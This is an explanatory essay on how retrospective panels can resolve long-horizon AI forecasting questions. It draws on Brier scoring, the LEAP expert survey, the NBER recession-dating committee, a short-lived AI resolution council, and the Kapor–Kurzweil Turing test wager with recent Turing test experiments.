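# Panels that judge long-horizon AI questions in hindsight: who sits on them, what they decide and how they are kept honest

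## What a retrospective panel is and when an AI question needs one

A retrospective panel is a group that judges a question after the fact, using criteria and procedures its organisers set beforehand. Forecasters, bettors and governments use these panels when they expect people to disagree about the answer even when the facts are known. The members may be economists on a standing committee, referees two bettors named in a contract, strangers voting online or, more recently, language models.

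Many questions about artificial intelligence need a retrospective panel. Many of those that matter most to policy concern the 2040s or later, and their answers often depend on terms whose meaning specialists dispute. Some ask about dangers that may never produce an observable event.

### Questions, resolutions and the Brier score

A forecasting question asks about a future event or quantity precisely enough that people can check the answer later. The resolution is the official answer, which organisers use to score forecasts or pay bets. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine whether the answer is yes, no or a particular date. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, compares these criteria to a legal contract because forecasters who take part accept them as the terms of scoring. Its example of a bad question is "When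 will the United States collapse?" It prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question is far easier to resolve, but someone worried about collapse might feel that it leaves out most of what worries them.

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that an AI system will pass a certain professional exam by the end of 2027. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none does. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 either way.

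The rule rewards honest reporting. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. But it takes many questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. If independent questions each have a true chance of 60 percent, a forecaster who always answers 70 percent does worse than one who always answers 60 percent by an average of only 0.01 per question, while chance typically shifts the difference on any single question by about ten times that much. Nearly 400 questions have to resolve before the expected gap is twice its standard error. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecast was sensible, and most of the large questions about AI will have only one outcome.

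Some questions will have no answer that fits the formula. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when what happened is unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. Since April 2023 it has also been able to annul a question when what happened is clear but the question didn't provide for it. Neither result counts towards anyone's score. The platform warns that good questions are harder to write when they concern the more distant future.

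### Where observation falls short

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert answered 80 percent, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

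Waiting is only part of the difficulty. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. A panelist in 2050 cannot observe how well a very good tax accountant worked in 2025, so somebody has to save that evidence now. Someone will also have to decide who counts as a panelist in 2050, since the Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 as a three-year survey, according to a summary posted beneath *Introducing LEAP* (2025). *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a simpler case of the same problem, in which a question relies on the reporting of a media outlet that then ceases to exist.

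Other questions, such as "Will human-level AI exist by the end of 2026?", fail because their terms are vague, even when they fall due soon. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took the announcement as proof that the term had become marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

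A numerical threshold does not always make a question easy to resolve. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an AI agent can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A question about whether any model would reach 90 percent would have had two defensible answers on the same day if it didn't specify the setup.

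Tighter wording can also produce a clear answer to the wrong question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes Metaculus's AGI definition on these grounds. The definition includes robotics, so a system that could do remote office work might still fail it. It leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. A retrospective panel makes much the same kind of judgment, but its members are told what to look for.

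The hardest questions are about how large a risk was when nothing happened. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project on why forecasters disagree about the danger from AI. The median pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points in their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If, for example, one of them gave 23 percent and the other 0.3 percent, and 2100 arrived without a catastrophe, their Brier scores would be about 0.053 and 0.00001, so the sceptic would easily have the better score.

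But both of them thought survival was more likely. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began undecided between the two should move only from 50 percent to about 56 percent in the sceptic's favour, since 0.997 ÷ (0.997 + 0.77) ≈ 0.56. If the catastrophe had happened, there might have been nobody left to score the forecasts. Whether 23 percent was reasonable depends on things the outcome doesn't settle, such as how close dangerous systems came to causing harm and whether the safeguards held because they were sound or by luck. Somebody has to weigh these to estimate the justified probability, meaning the probability that a competent forecaster could have defended with the evidence available when the forecast was made.

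### When a panel is worth its cost

Many AI questions need no panel. The same LEAP survey asked how long a software task AI systems could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Anyone can settle that by looking up METR's figure. Metaculus relies on such questions. Under its *Question writing* guidance, it rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough. For questions that might rank in the top 1 percent by impact, the platform can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide.

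Organisers can also avoid the wait by asking about nearer events that bear on the distant one and scoring those forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because short-run questions resolve cleanly but their bearing on the long run is debatable. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions that participants found, due to resolve in 2030, would close the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5 percent, which is useful but leaves nearly all of the disagreement unresolved.

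Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which doesn't need the outcome. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, and score the predictions within days. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasters scored this way with others scored on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The result is encouraging, but the comparison needed questions with checkable answers, which need the method least. Forecasters who share a mistake will also predict one another very well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a silver standard, to use beside the gold standard of real outcomes.

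A panel is worth convening when the question matters, nobody today can name a source that will publish the answer, and people will still want a verdict on the question itself after its proxies have resolved.

### What a charter has to fix

The charter is the document that sets up a panel. It has to cover eight choices, whatever the subject. If it leaves one out, someone will make that choice later, probably with a stake in the result.

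1. The task. The panel may decide whether an event occurred, or it may decide what probability was justified beforehand. These call for different evidence and perhaps for different people.
2. The members: how many, with what expertise and with what interests. When LEAP began, 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In a vote on whether AGI exists, some of them could be ruling on their employers' products.
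3. Their successors. If a member of a Resolution Council is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement. That is a sensible rule for as long as there is a Metaculus.
4. The evidence. A charter can confine panelists to an evidence file, a fixed set of documents and data. If they are to judge a past probability, it also needs a cut-off date, after which no evidence may count.
5. The instructions, which tell panelists how to read the criteria: by the letter or by the evident purpose, how sure they must be before they answer yes, and what to do with a case that no one foresaw.
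6. The voting rule. LEAP's AGI question uses a simple majority. A panel could instead require two thirds, or take the median of its members' numbers.
7. The form of the verdict, which may be a yes or no, a date, a probability or a range.
8. What the panel publishes, and when. It could release the bare verdict, or add its reasons, the dissents and each member's vote.

The form of a panel's verdict determines what a forecast of it means. LEAP asked its experts to predict what share of panelists, in December 2030, would choose a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose the rapid one. The Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a reader objected, in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, that an expected share of the vote is not a probability. The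 reader noted that a forecast that a candidate will take 55 percent of the vote does not give that candidate a 55 percent chance of winning. If the panel's verdict is a split vote, forecasts of the split are forecasts of the panelists' opinions, so a reader who wants the chance of the event needs a different question.

### Five approaches, and where they part

Existing practice offers five ways to judge a question in hindsight. A standing committee of experts can rule on cases as they arise, as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee does when it dates American recessions. Two parties can agree in advance on a test and its judges, as Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil did for their bet on whether a computer will pass as human by 2029. Crypto prediction markets let holders of a digital token vote on what happened, and those who vote against the majority risk losing money. Language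 models can read the evidence and return a verdict in minutes, as many times as needed. Official reviewers can re-examine old intelligence estimates or climate projections to judge whether the reasoning was sound, regardless of the outcome.

Supporters of these models disagree about whether a panel should decide if an event happened or what probability was justified. They differ over how much a panel can recover of what people could have known at the time, and how far careful wording can settle a case before any judge sees it. They also dispute how consistent judges are, and therefore how many a panel needs, and how best to protect a panel against pressure, money and loyalty. Finally, they disagree about succession, which hardly matters for a five-year bet but may be decisive for a question about 2070.

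Few panels have yet judged long-horizon AI questions. LEAP's votes are still to come, and the expert panel that was to verify any declaration of AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to have been dropped from the deal in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other fields, and whether it applies to AI has to be argued case by case. Economists who date recessions, for example, make the same kind of decision repeatedly using official statistics, whereas a panel on AGI might decide only once, using measures that do not exist yet, with some members holding shares in the companies concerned. Findings about how much judges disagree when they read the same file probably apply better to AI, because they concern human judgment more than the subject of the file, though a panel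 of AI specialists could still be unusual.

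## A standing expert committee: the NBER model

No American law defines a recession, and the federal government doesn't declare one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). A handful of economics professors do so instead, on the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit organisation. The committee has no formula or deadline, and it usually announces a recession after most people have noticed it. Economists and newspapers still use its dates, and Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, knew of no rival set of modern dates that attracts significant attention.

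One argument for a standing committee is that a single trusted referee stops people from picking whichever dates suit their case. Christina and David Romer made this point while both were members of the committee. Another is that experts who are free to weigh the evidence can handle events no rule-writer foresaw, such as the 2020 pandemic.

### How the committee reaches a date

The committee looks for the months when economic activity peaked and when it hit bottom, called the trough, and the recession is the period between them. The decline must be significant, be spread across the economy and last more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a decline must meet each of these criteria to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

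Members read six monthly series, nearly all from federal statistical agencies: personal income excluding government transfers, jobs on employers' payrolls, employment reported by households, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. They adjust the money figures for inflation. No rule fixes the weights, though in recent decades the committee has relied most on income and payroll jobs, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. The committee dates turning points by quarter separately, giving equal weight to gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up spending, and gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up earnings and in theory equals GDP.

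In spring 2020 the payroll count, normally the committee's most trusted measure of employment, overstated how many people were working because it included furloughed workers who were still being paid. The committee turned to the household survey, which leaves them out. Both surveys cover the part of the month around the 12th, so they missed the collapse in late March. To track that collapse, members looked at new claims for unemployment insurance, a series they usually give little weight.

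They also had to decide whether a slump that might end within weeks could count as a recession. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020), they concluded that this one did, even if it proved brief, because the fall was so deep and broad. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put its length at two months, making it the shortest American recession on record. The previous shortest had lasted six months. A rule written in 2019 that required four months of decline would have excluded this recession despite its unprecedented size.

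The bureau's president appoints the members after consulting the committee's chair and the bureau's board, and appoints the chair with the approval of the board's executive committee. Robert Hall of Stanford chaired the committee from 1978 until 2024, when Valerie Ramey succeeded him. Eight professors, including the bureau's president, took part in the 2020 decision.

The committee waits partly because agencies revise their figures and partly because it doesn't want to reverse a verdict. Before it announces a trough, it has to be confident enough of the recovery to treat any later downturn as a new recession. The table uses NBER data to give the wait for each turning point the committee has announced since 1980.

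| Peak | Announced | Months later | Trough | Announced | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
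| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The committee took about seven months on average to announce a peak and about fifteen to announce a trough. In 1991 and 2020, the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun. The trough of November 2001 was hard to date because the indicators conflicted. The committee relied on GDP, which by July 2003 was 3.3 percent above its old peak, even though employment hadn't begun to recover.

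The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) pointed out that policymakers can't wait this long if they hope to soften a recession. Another fifteen months is a minor delay for a forecasting platform that has already waited twenty years for an answer.

### A century of changing criteria

Romer and Romer found that the methods behind the bureau's list of recessions, which goes back to 1854, changed a great deal, even though the list looks like one continuous record. Wesley Mitchell, the bureau's first research director, and his colleagues published the first dates in 1929. They worked from written accounts of business conditions and a few general indexes, which probably measured activity against its trend. Measuring against trend tends to put peaks earlier and troughs later than dating recessions by actual declines.

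In 1946 Mitchell and Arthur Burns set out stricter rules. They used data series without removing the trend, required a full cycle in any one series to last at least 15 months, and, where a series flattened at the top, chose the last month of the plateau as the peak. They admitted that most of the existing dates were "originally fixed in something of a hurry" and should be reviewed.

The evidence changed even more than the rules. For the Great Depression, Burns and Mitchell listed 40 series, including pig iron production and freight car loadings. Their successors in the 1960s relied on the unemployment rate, which the modern committee doesn't use for dating. As late as 1977, seven of the bureau's 19 series were in current dollars, so inflation could hide a fall in output. Today's committee uses only inflation-adjusted measures. Since the Romers wrote, it has added consumer spending and the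 household employment survey to its main list.

The Romers conclude that the dates before the Depression are "not remotely comparable" with the modern ones, and that the bureau should redo them or present them separately. They would also define a recession as a rapid rise in economic slack, meaning unused workers and capacity, rather than as a decline in activity. Where normal growth is close to zero, small dips in output are common and don't mean much. In Japan, for example, output fell often enough between 2012 and 2018 to suggest four possible recessions, while unemployment drifted steadily down.

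Since 1978 the committee has never changed a date it announced. That record is less impressive if nobody has reviewed the old dates. The last revision, in 1975, moved three peaks by a month each and one trough by three months. The Romers argue that another review is overdue. Their statistical analysis gives only a 21 percent chance that the economy was in recession in the first quarter of 2008, although the committee dates the peak to December 2007. A panel that expects to sit for decades should therefore date each version of its criteria and decide in advance whether old verdicts stand when the criteria change.

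### The 2022 dispute

In July 2022 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, reported that GDP had fallen for a second consecutive quarter, shrinking at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter and 0.9 percent in the second. By a popular rule of thumb, that was a recession. The rule had a decent record, as nine of the 11 recessions since 1950 included at least two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, according to Money and Banking's *Sahm indicator*.

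The committee did not declare a recession. Gross domestic income had risen at a rate of 1.8 percent in the first quarter of 2022, as Money and Banking's *No Recession . . . Yet* (2022) pointed out, and the labour market was strong. The Dallas Fed's *U.S. likely didn’t slip into recession in early 2022* concluded that most indicators were strong evidence against a recession that quarter.

BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) then revised the second quarter of 2022 from a fall in GDP of 0.6 percent to a rise of 0.3 percent, so the two-quarter rule no longer showed a recession. BEA (2026) has since reopened the data from 2021 onwards, and the figure may have changed again. A forecasting question based on the rule could have resolved yes in 2022 and looked wrong two years later. Its writer could have avoided this by specifying the first published estimates, but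 then forecasters would have been predicting those estimates. The rule can also miss a recession, as it did in 2001, when GDP didn't fall for two consecutive quarters.

A more sophisticated rule worked well in 2022. The economist James Hamilton's model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, each with its own average growth rate, and that it has a fixed chance of switching in any quarter. The model uses no definition of a recession. When Romer and Romer fitted a simple version to GDP growth from 1947 to 2019, average growth was 3.9 percent a year in one state and −1.6 percent in the other. The economy spent 14 percent of its time in the bad state, for an average of 3.3 quarters at a time. The estimated probability of being in the bad state was usually close to zero or one, and the bad spells closely matched the committee's recessions.

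This is probably the best evidence that the committee's verdicts reflect something real. It also suggests that a formula could do much of the committee's work. Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet had built an index on the same idea and decided in advance to declare a recession only if it reached 65 percent. Econbrowser (2022), the blog that publishes the index, put it at 37.4 percent after the second fall in GDP. So a public rule using GDP alone gave the same answer as the committee on the day the data came out. The 2022 dispute is therefore evidence against the two-quarter rule rather than rules in general.

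Claudia Sahm's rule shows that a good formula can mislead in unusual conditions. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. It had caught all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also signalled too early twice, and once, in 1976, when there was no recession. In July 2024 it reached 0.53 points, signalling a recession again. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm was not concerned that a recession was under way. About a third of the rise in unemployment over the previous year came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, and output was still growing. The committee has not identified a peak later than February 2020.

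Sahm had designed the rule to trigger government stimulus, where a false alarm may well do less harm than a delay. But when she set its signal aside, she looked at the other evidence, as the committee does. Romer and Romer suggest that the committee could specify how large and how fast a movement in the main series would normally count as a recession, and use its judgment only for cases that don't fit. Forecasters would then know roughly what they were predicting, and the committee could still handle a year like 2020.

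### Dating an AI milestone

Suppose a panel has to name the month in which AI began to do most software engineering. It could adapt the committee's three tests and ask how much of the work AI does, across how many kinds of employer, and whether the change lasted. No single series would be enough, so the panel might read:

- the share of accepted code changes that AI agents wrote, at a fixed sample of companies and public projects
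- the share of those changes that people accepted without substantial rewriting
- the hours engineers spend on writing, reviewing and planning software
- employment, vacancies and pay for software engineers
- spending on coding agents compared with engineers' wages
- the length of software tasks that AI can complete reliably, which METR already measures.

These would sometimes conflict, as GDP and employment did in 2003. Suppose a company's engineers used to produce 100 units of software a year. AI makes software so cheap that the company now produces 390 units, of which the engineers produce 90 and AI produces 300. AI does 77 percent of the work, but the engineers do only a tenth less than before. Whether AI does "most software engineering" at this company depends on whether the panel counts all the software the company makes now or only the work that people used to do. The charter should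 settle that before anyone makes a forecast.

The analogy with recessions is good up to this point. The change is gradual, every measure is imperfect, agencies and companies will correct their figures, and there is no hurry. An experienced group that reads all the evidence and explains its choice seems better suited to the task than a threshold on one benchmark.

The analogy is weaker here because the committee can compare each new downturn with the average of earlier ones, while a one-off AI milestone has no earlier cases. Nobody can fit Hamilton's model to a single event or use it to check whether the panel treats similar cases alike. Organisers could partly fix this by asking the same panel several similar questions, such as when AI began to do most translation, customer support or bookkeeping in different countries. The panel would then have a record before it judged the most important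 question.

An AI milestone may also have no natural date. Recessions stand out in the data, which is why Hamilton's model so rarely gives an ambiguous result, but AI's share of software work could climb smoothly through 50 percent. Suppose the share rises by two percentage points a month and the panel can measure it only to within ten points. The date is then uncertain by five months in either direction, however good the members' judgment is, so a range of months would be a more honest verdict than a single month.

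The biggest difference is who holds the evidence. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) charts the main series the committee follows, mostly from official statistics, and any reader can do the same. If the committee named an implausible date, hundreds of economists could show that it didn't fit the data. Much of the best evidence about software engineering, such as usage logs and internal productivity studies, belongs to AI labs and their customers, who may refuse to share it or share only what flatters them. A panel that used only public data would be easier to check but would know less. For a panel to be both well informed and easy to check, organisers would need companies to agree years before the verdict on what they will report, while nobody knows who will benefit from the figures.

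### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small organisation run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, tried to create a standing panel for AI questions. Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* presented the panel as one of three tools, along with a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions about AI progress with detailed resolution conditions.

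The founders wanted the council to answer questions that ordinary resolution criteria handle badly, including counterfactual ones. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The technology very probably existed by then, but strictly speaking the forecast failed, because nobody had tried to build the program. The council could instead judge whether researchers would almost certainly have succeeded if they had tried. It could also compare results across two benchmarks when the field had moved from one to the other, or decide what counted as "hard-coded domain knowledge". The most ambitious idea was to have forecasters predict the council's opinions, such as how plausible it would find a particular safety research agenda in three years.

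A forecasting project requested a verdict from the AI Forecasting Resolution Council by filling in a form with the exact question, its deadline for an answer, and whether the request was public or private. The council promised to say within a week whether it could take the case. Forecasters were supposed to see the same wording as the council's members, and staff might prepare a briefing before the vote. The council was to have at least five members with technical backgrounds in AI, from different organisations and specialities, who would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority. They wouldn't have to give reasons, whereas the recession committee publishes a statement with each date. Verdicts would go into the dictionary to guide later cases.

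The council seems to have stopped work early. Its founders planned a first round of about a year, and there is little public trace of any verdict. The design was sensible and the problems it addressed remain, so the council probably struggled because it had to win authority and customers at the same time. The NBER had been publishing recession dates for 32 years when the Commerce Department began printing them in 1961, and even then the department didn't endorse them. The council offered to settle questions that might fall due a decade later, but it was funded by a single grant and had no assured future beyond its first round, so a platform writing a question about 2030 had little reason to depend on it.

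## Judges and a test agreed in advance: the Kapor–Kurzweil wager and other Long Bets

Two people who disagree about the future can write a test together and agree on how to choose its judges, without relying on a standing committee. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs Long Bets as a public register of such wagers.

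Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil knew who would win, so neither could shape the test to fit the result. Both also had reason to want a hard test, since Kapor was betting that the machine would fail and Kurzweil would prove little by winning on an easy one. They roughly agreed on what a pass would mean, which people who argue over whether AGI has arrived rarely do. Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. Kapor thought that a machine without a body or feelings could not fool a smart judge who asked about either.

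The agreement held up against a weak claim in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether that test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and that Kapor replied "Not at all". Kurzweil also found the chatbot lacking, although he stood to gain from the claim.

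### The 2002 rules

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules, which work as follows.

1. A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil or someone he names takes one seat, and Kapor or someone he names takes another. Those two choose a third member to represent a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
2. Kurzweil, any committee member or the Foundation can call a test session and pick the computer. Kurzweil or a committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to find the money for it, and the Foundation need not hold more than two of these early sessions.
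3. For each trial, the committee appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation.
4. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories. One trial takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.
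5. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.

The computer has to pass two tests. It passes the first if at least two of the three judges label it human. It passes the second if its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both before the end of 2029.

The rules also cover the absence of either man, which is sensible because both will be about 80 by then. If one is unavailable and has not named a replacement, the Foundation must try to appoint the person who best represents the views in the essay he attached to the bet. Kapor argued in his that a computer that learned from scanned books would miss the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. Even with this essay as a guide, his replacement would have to guess how Kapor would judge a language model that learned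 mostly from text and can talk fluently about having a body.

The two men can change the rules by agreement, but only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible to carry out, or in conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the committee makes the changes instead, so each has a veto only while both are available. If Kapor dropped out, his replacement and the middle member might be able to change the rules over Kurzweil's objection. Changes also have no deadline, so a committee could rewrite the test after watching a computer pass it, which would lose the main benefit of agreeing in advance. A charter should fix a date after which nobody can alter the test.

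The wager requires judges, foils and committee members to be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, and Kurzweil gave "the use of an external computer" as an example of enhancement. That definition is already outdated, because taken literally it excludes nearly everyone who works at a desk. A sensible committee would read it as banning such help only during the test.

### The chance of passing

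Suppose each judge independently has a chance p of labelling the computer human. All three do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). The computer's chance of fooling at least two judges is the sum, 3p² − 2p³. This is 50 percent if p is 0.5, and 82 percent if p is 0.73, the highest rate in the experiments described below.

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated, but all three question the same machine and compare it with the same foils. Dull or evasive foils may mislead all three judges, and all three may catch the machine if it has a well-known verbal habit. If the judges always agree, the chance of fooling at least two of them is p, or 73 percent instead of 82.

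A judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, and picks one at random, will miss the computer three times in four, so p is 0.75 rather than 0.5. A machine that judges cannot tell from a person would then pass the first test 84 percent of the time. The ranking test is harder. If the judges rank the four candidates at random, the computer passes with probability 9/16, or 56 percent, which is above half because ties count in its favour. If judges always label their lowest-ranked candidate the machine, any computer that passes the ranking test also passes the first, so an indistinguishable machine would pass the whole trial only 56 percent of the time.

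This makes the lack of a method for combining trial results a serious omission. The rules require at least three trials. If these are independent, the perfect imitator has an 18 percent chance of passing all three, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and a 92 percent chance of passing at least one. The committee could therefore largely decide the bet by choosing among these thresholds after the interviews. The rules also leave the committee to decide how to break its own deadlocks, which would be hard to agree on once it was deadlocked.

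### Recent Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known modern version of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers gave some models only basic instructions and told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

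Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 percent of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same persona 56 percent of the time. Without the persona, the rates for the two models fell to 36 and 38 percent. The rate for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23 percent, which suggests that most interrogators were paying attention.

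Five minutes is much less than two hours, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and a newer model, GPT-5. Interrogators chose it over the person 59 percent of the time. They still couldn't tell the difference, but the change of model makes it hard to know what effect the extra ten minutes had. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more, or with expert interrogators, might be harder to pass. The wager's rules already provide for two-hour interviews and allow the committee to choose experts.

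The choice of judges could matter a great deal. LLaMa with the persona won 45 percent of its games among the undergraduates and 65 percent among the online workers. If those rates carried over to the wager, the chance of fooling at least two of three independent judges would be 43 percent with undergraduates and 72 percent with online workers. The undergraduates may have been harder to fool because they could ask fellow students about campus life. A committee that picks judges and foils from the same town or profession would make the test harder for the computer under the same rules.

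A longer test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English. They also had the model write its own role instructions, so its performance depended less on the researcher's skill. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

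The model passed by the preregistered criterion. Still, 36 games are too few to rule out that such judges would be right about two times in three. Although the games were long, the judges asked only about five questions each on average. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, which misled them more often than it helped.

These experiments offer little support for Kapor's advice to probe human experience. Jones and Bergen found that such questions were among the least effective, perhaps because models have read so much about love and the weather. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. But Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could use the slang and get the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Kapor's advice may still work for judges who share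 an unusual experience with the human foils.

### How the wager stands

The bet is still open. Its Long Bets page showed no winner in April 2026, and no session under the 2002 rules seems to have happened. The experiments above don't settle it, though they used models older than GPT-6 Astra and a current model would probably do better.

In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance of winning. A month later, the chance was 52 percent on a similar question, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The gap may come mostly from uncertainty about the test rather than about AI, because even a forecaster who is sure that a machine could pass must consider whether anybody will organise at least 72 hours of interviews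 and how the committee will interpret its rules.

Under the general rules of Long Bets, Kapor and Kurzweil could settle their wager without the test or its judges if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise, the Long Now Foundation decides.

If they don't agree, they will probably argue about what the test measures. Jones and Bergen suggest it measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Only 12 percent of their interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Kapor's side could use this to argue that the rules no longer serve Turing's intent, one of the four grounds for changing them. Kurzweil's side could use the same ground if a highly intelligent machine failed because its developer had trained it to admit it was an AI.

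The committee is instructed to follow Turing's paper on anything the rules don't cover, but the paper won't resolve much, since it doesn't specify how long the interviews should be or who should judge. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman, and that the five minutes of questioning and 70 percent rate of correct identification many people treat as his standard for a pass come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000.

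### A bet on a number and a bet on a cause

The investor Warren Buffett made a Long Bet that from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a portfolio of funds that invest in hedge funds, after all fees and costs. His opponent, Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners, conceded in May 2017, seven months early. The terms specified the index, the dates and the treatment of fees in advance, so no judge had to interpret them.

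The result didn't settle whether hedge funds are worth their fees, which is a broader question than how one portfolio did in one decade. Seides blamed the loss on unexpectedly good returns from the index, though those returns were close to the historical average. The bet worked because both men accepted a narrower question that they could answer.

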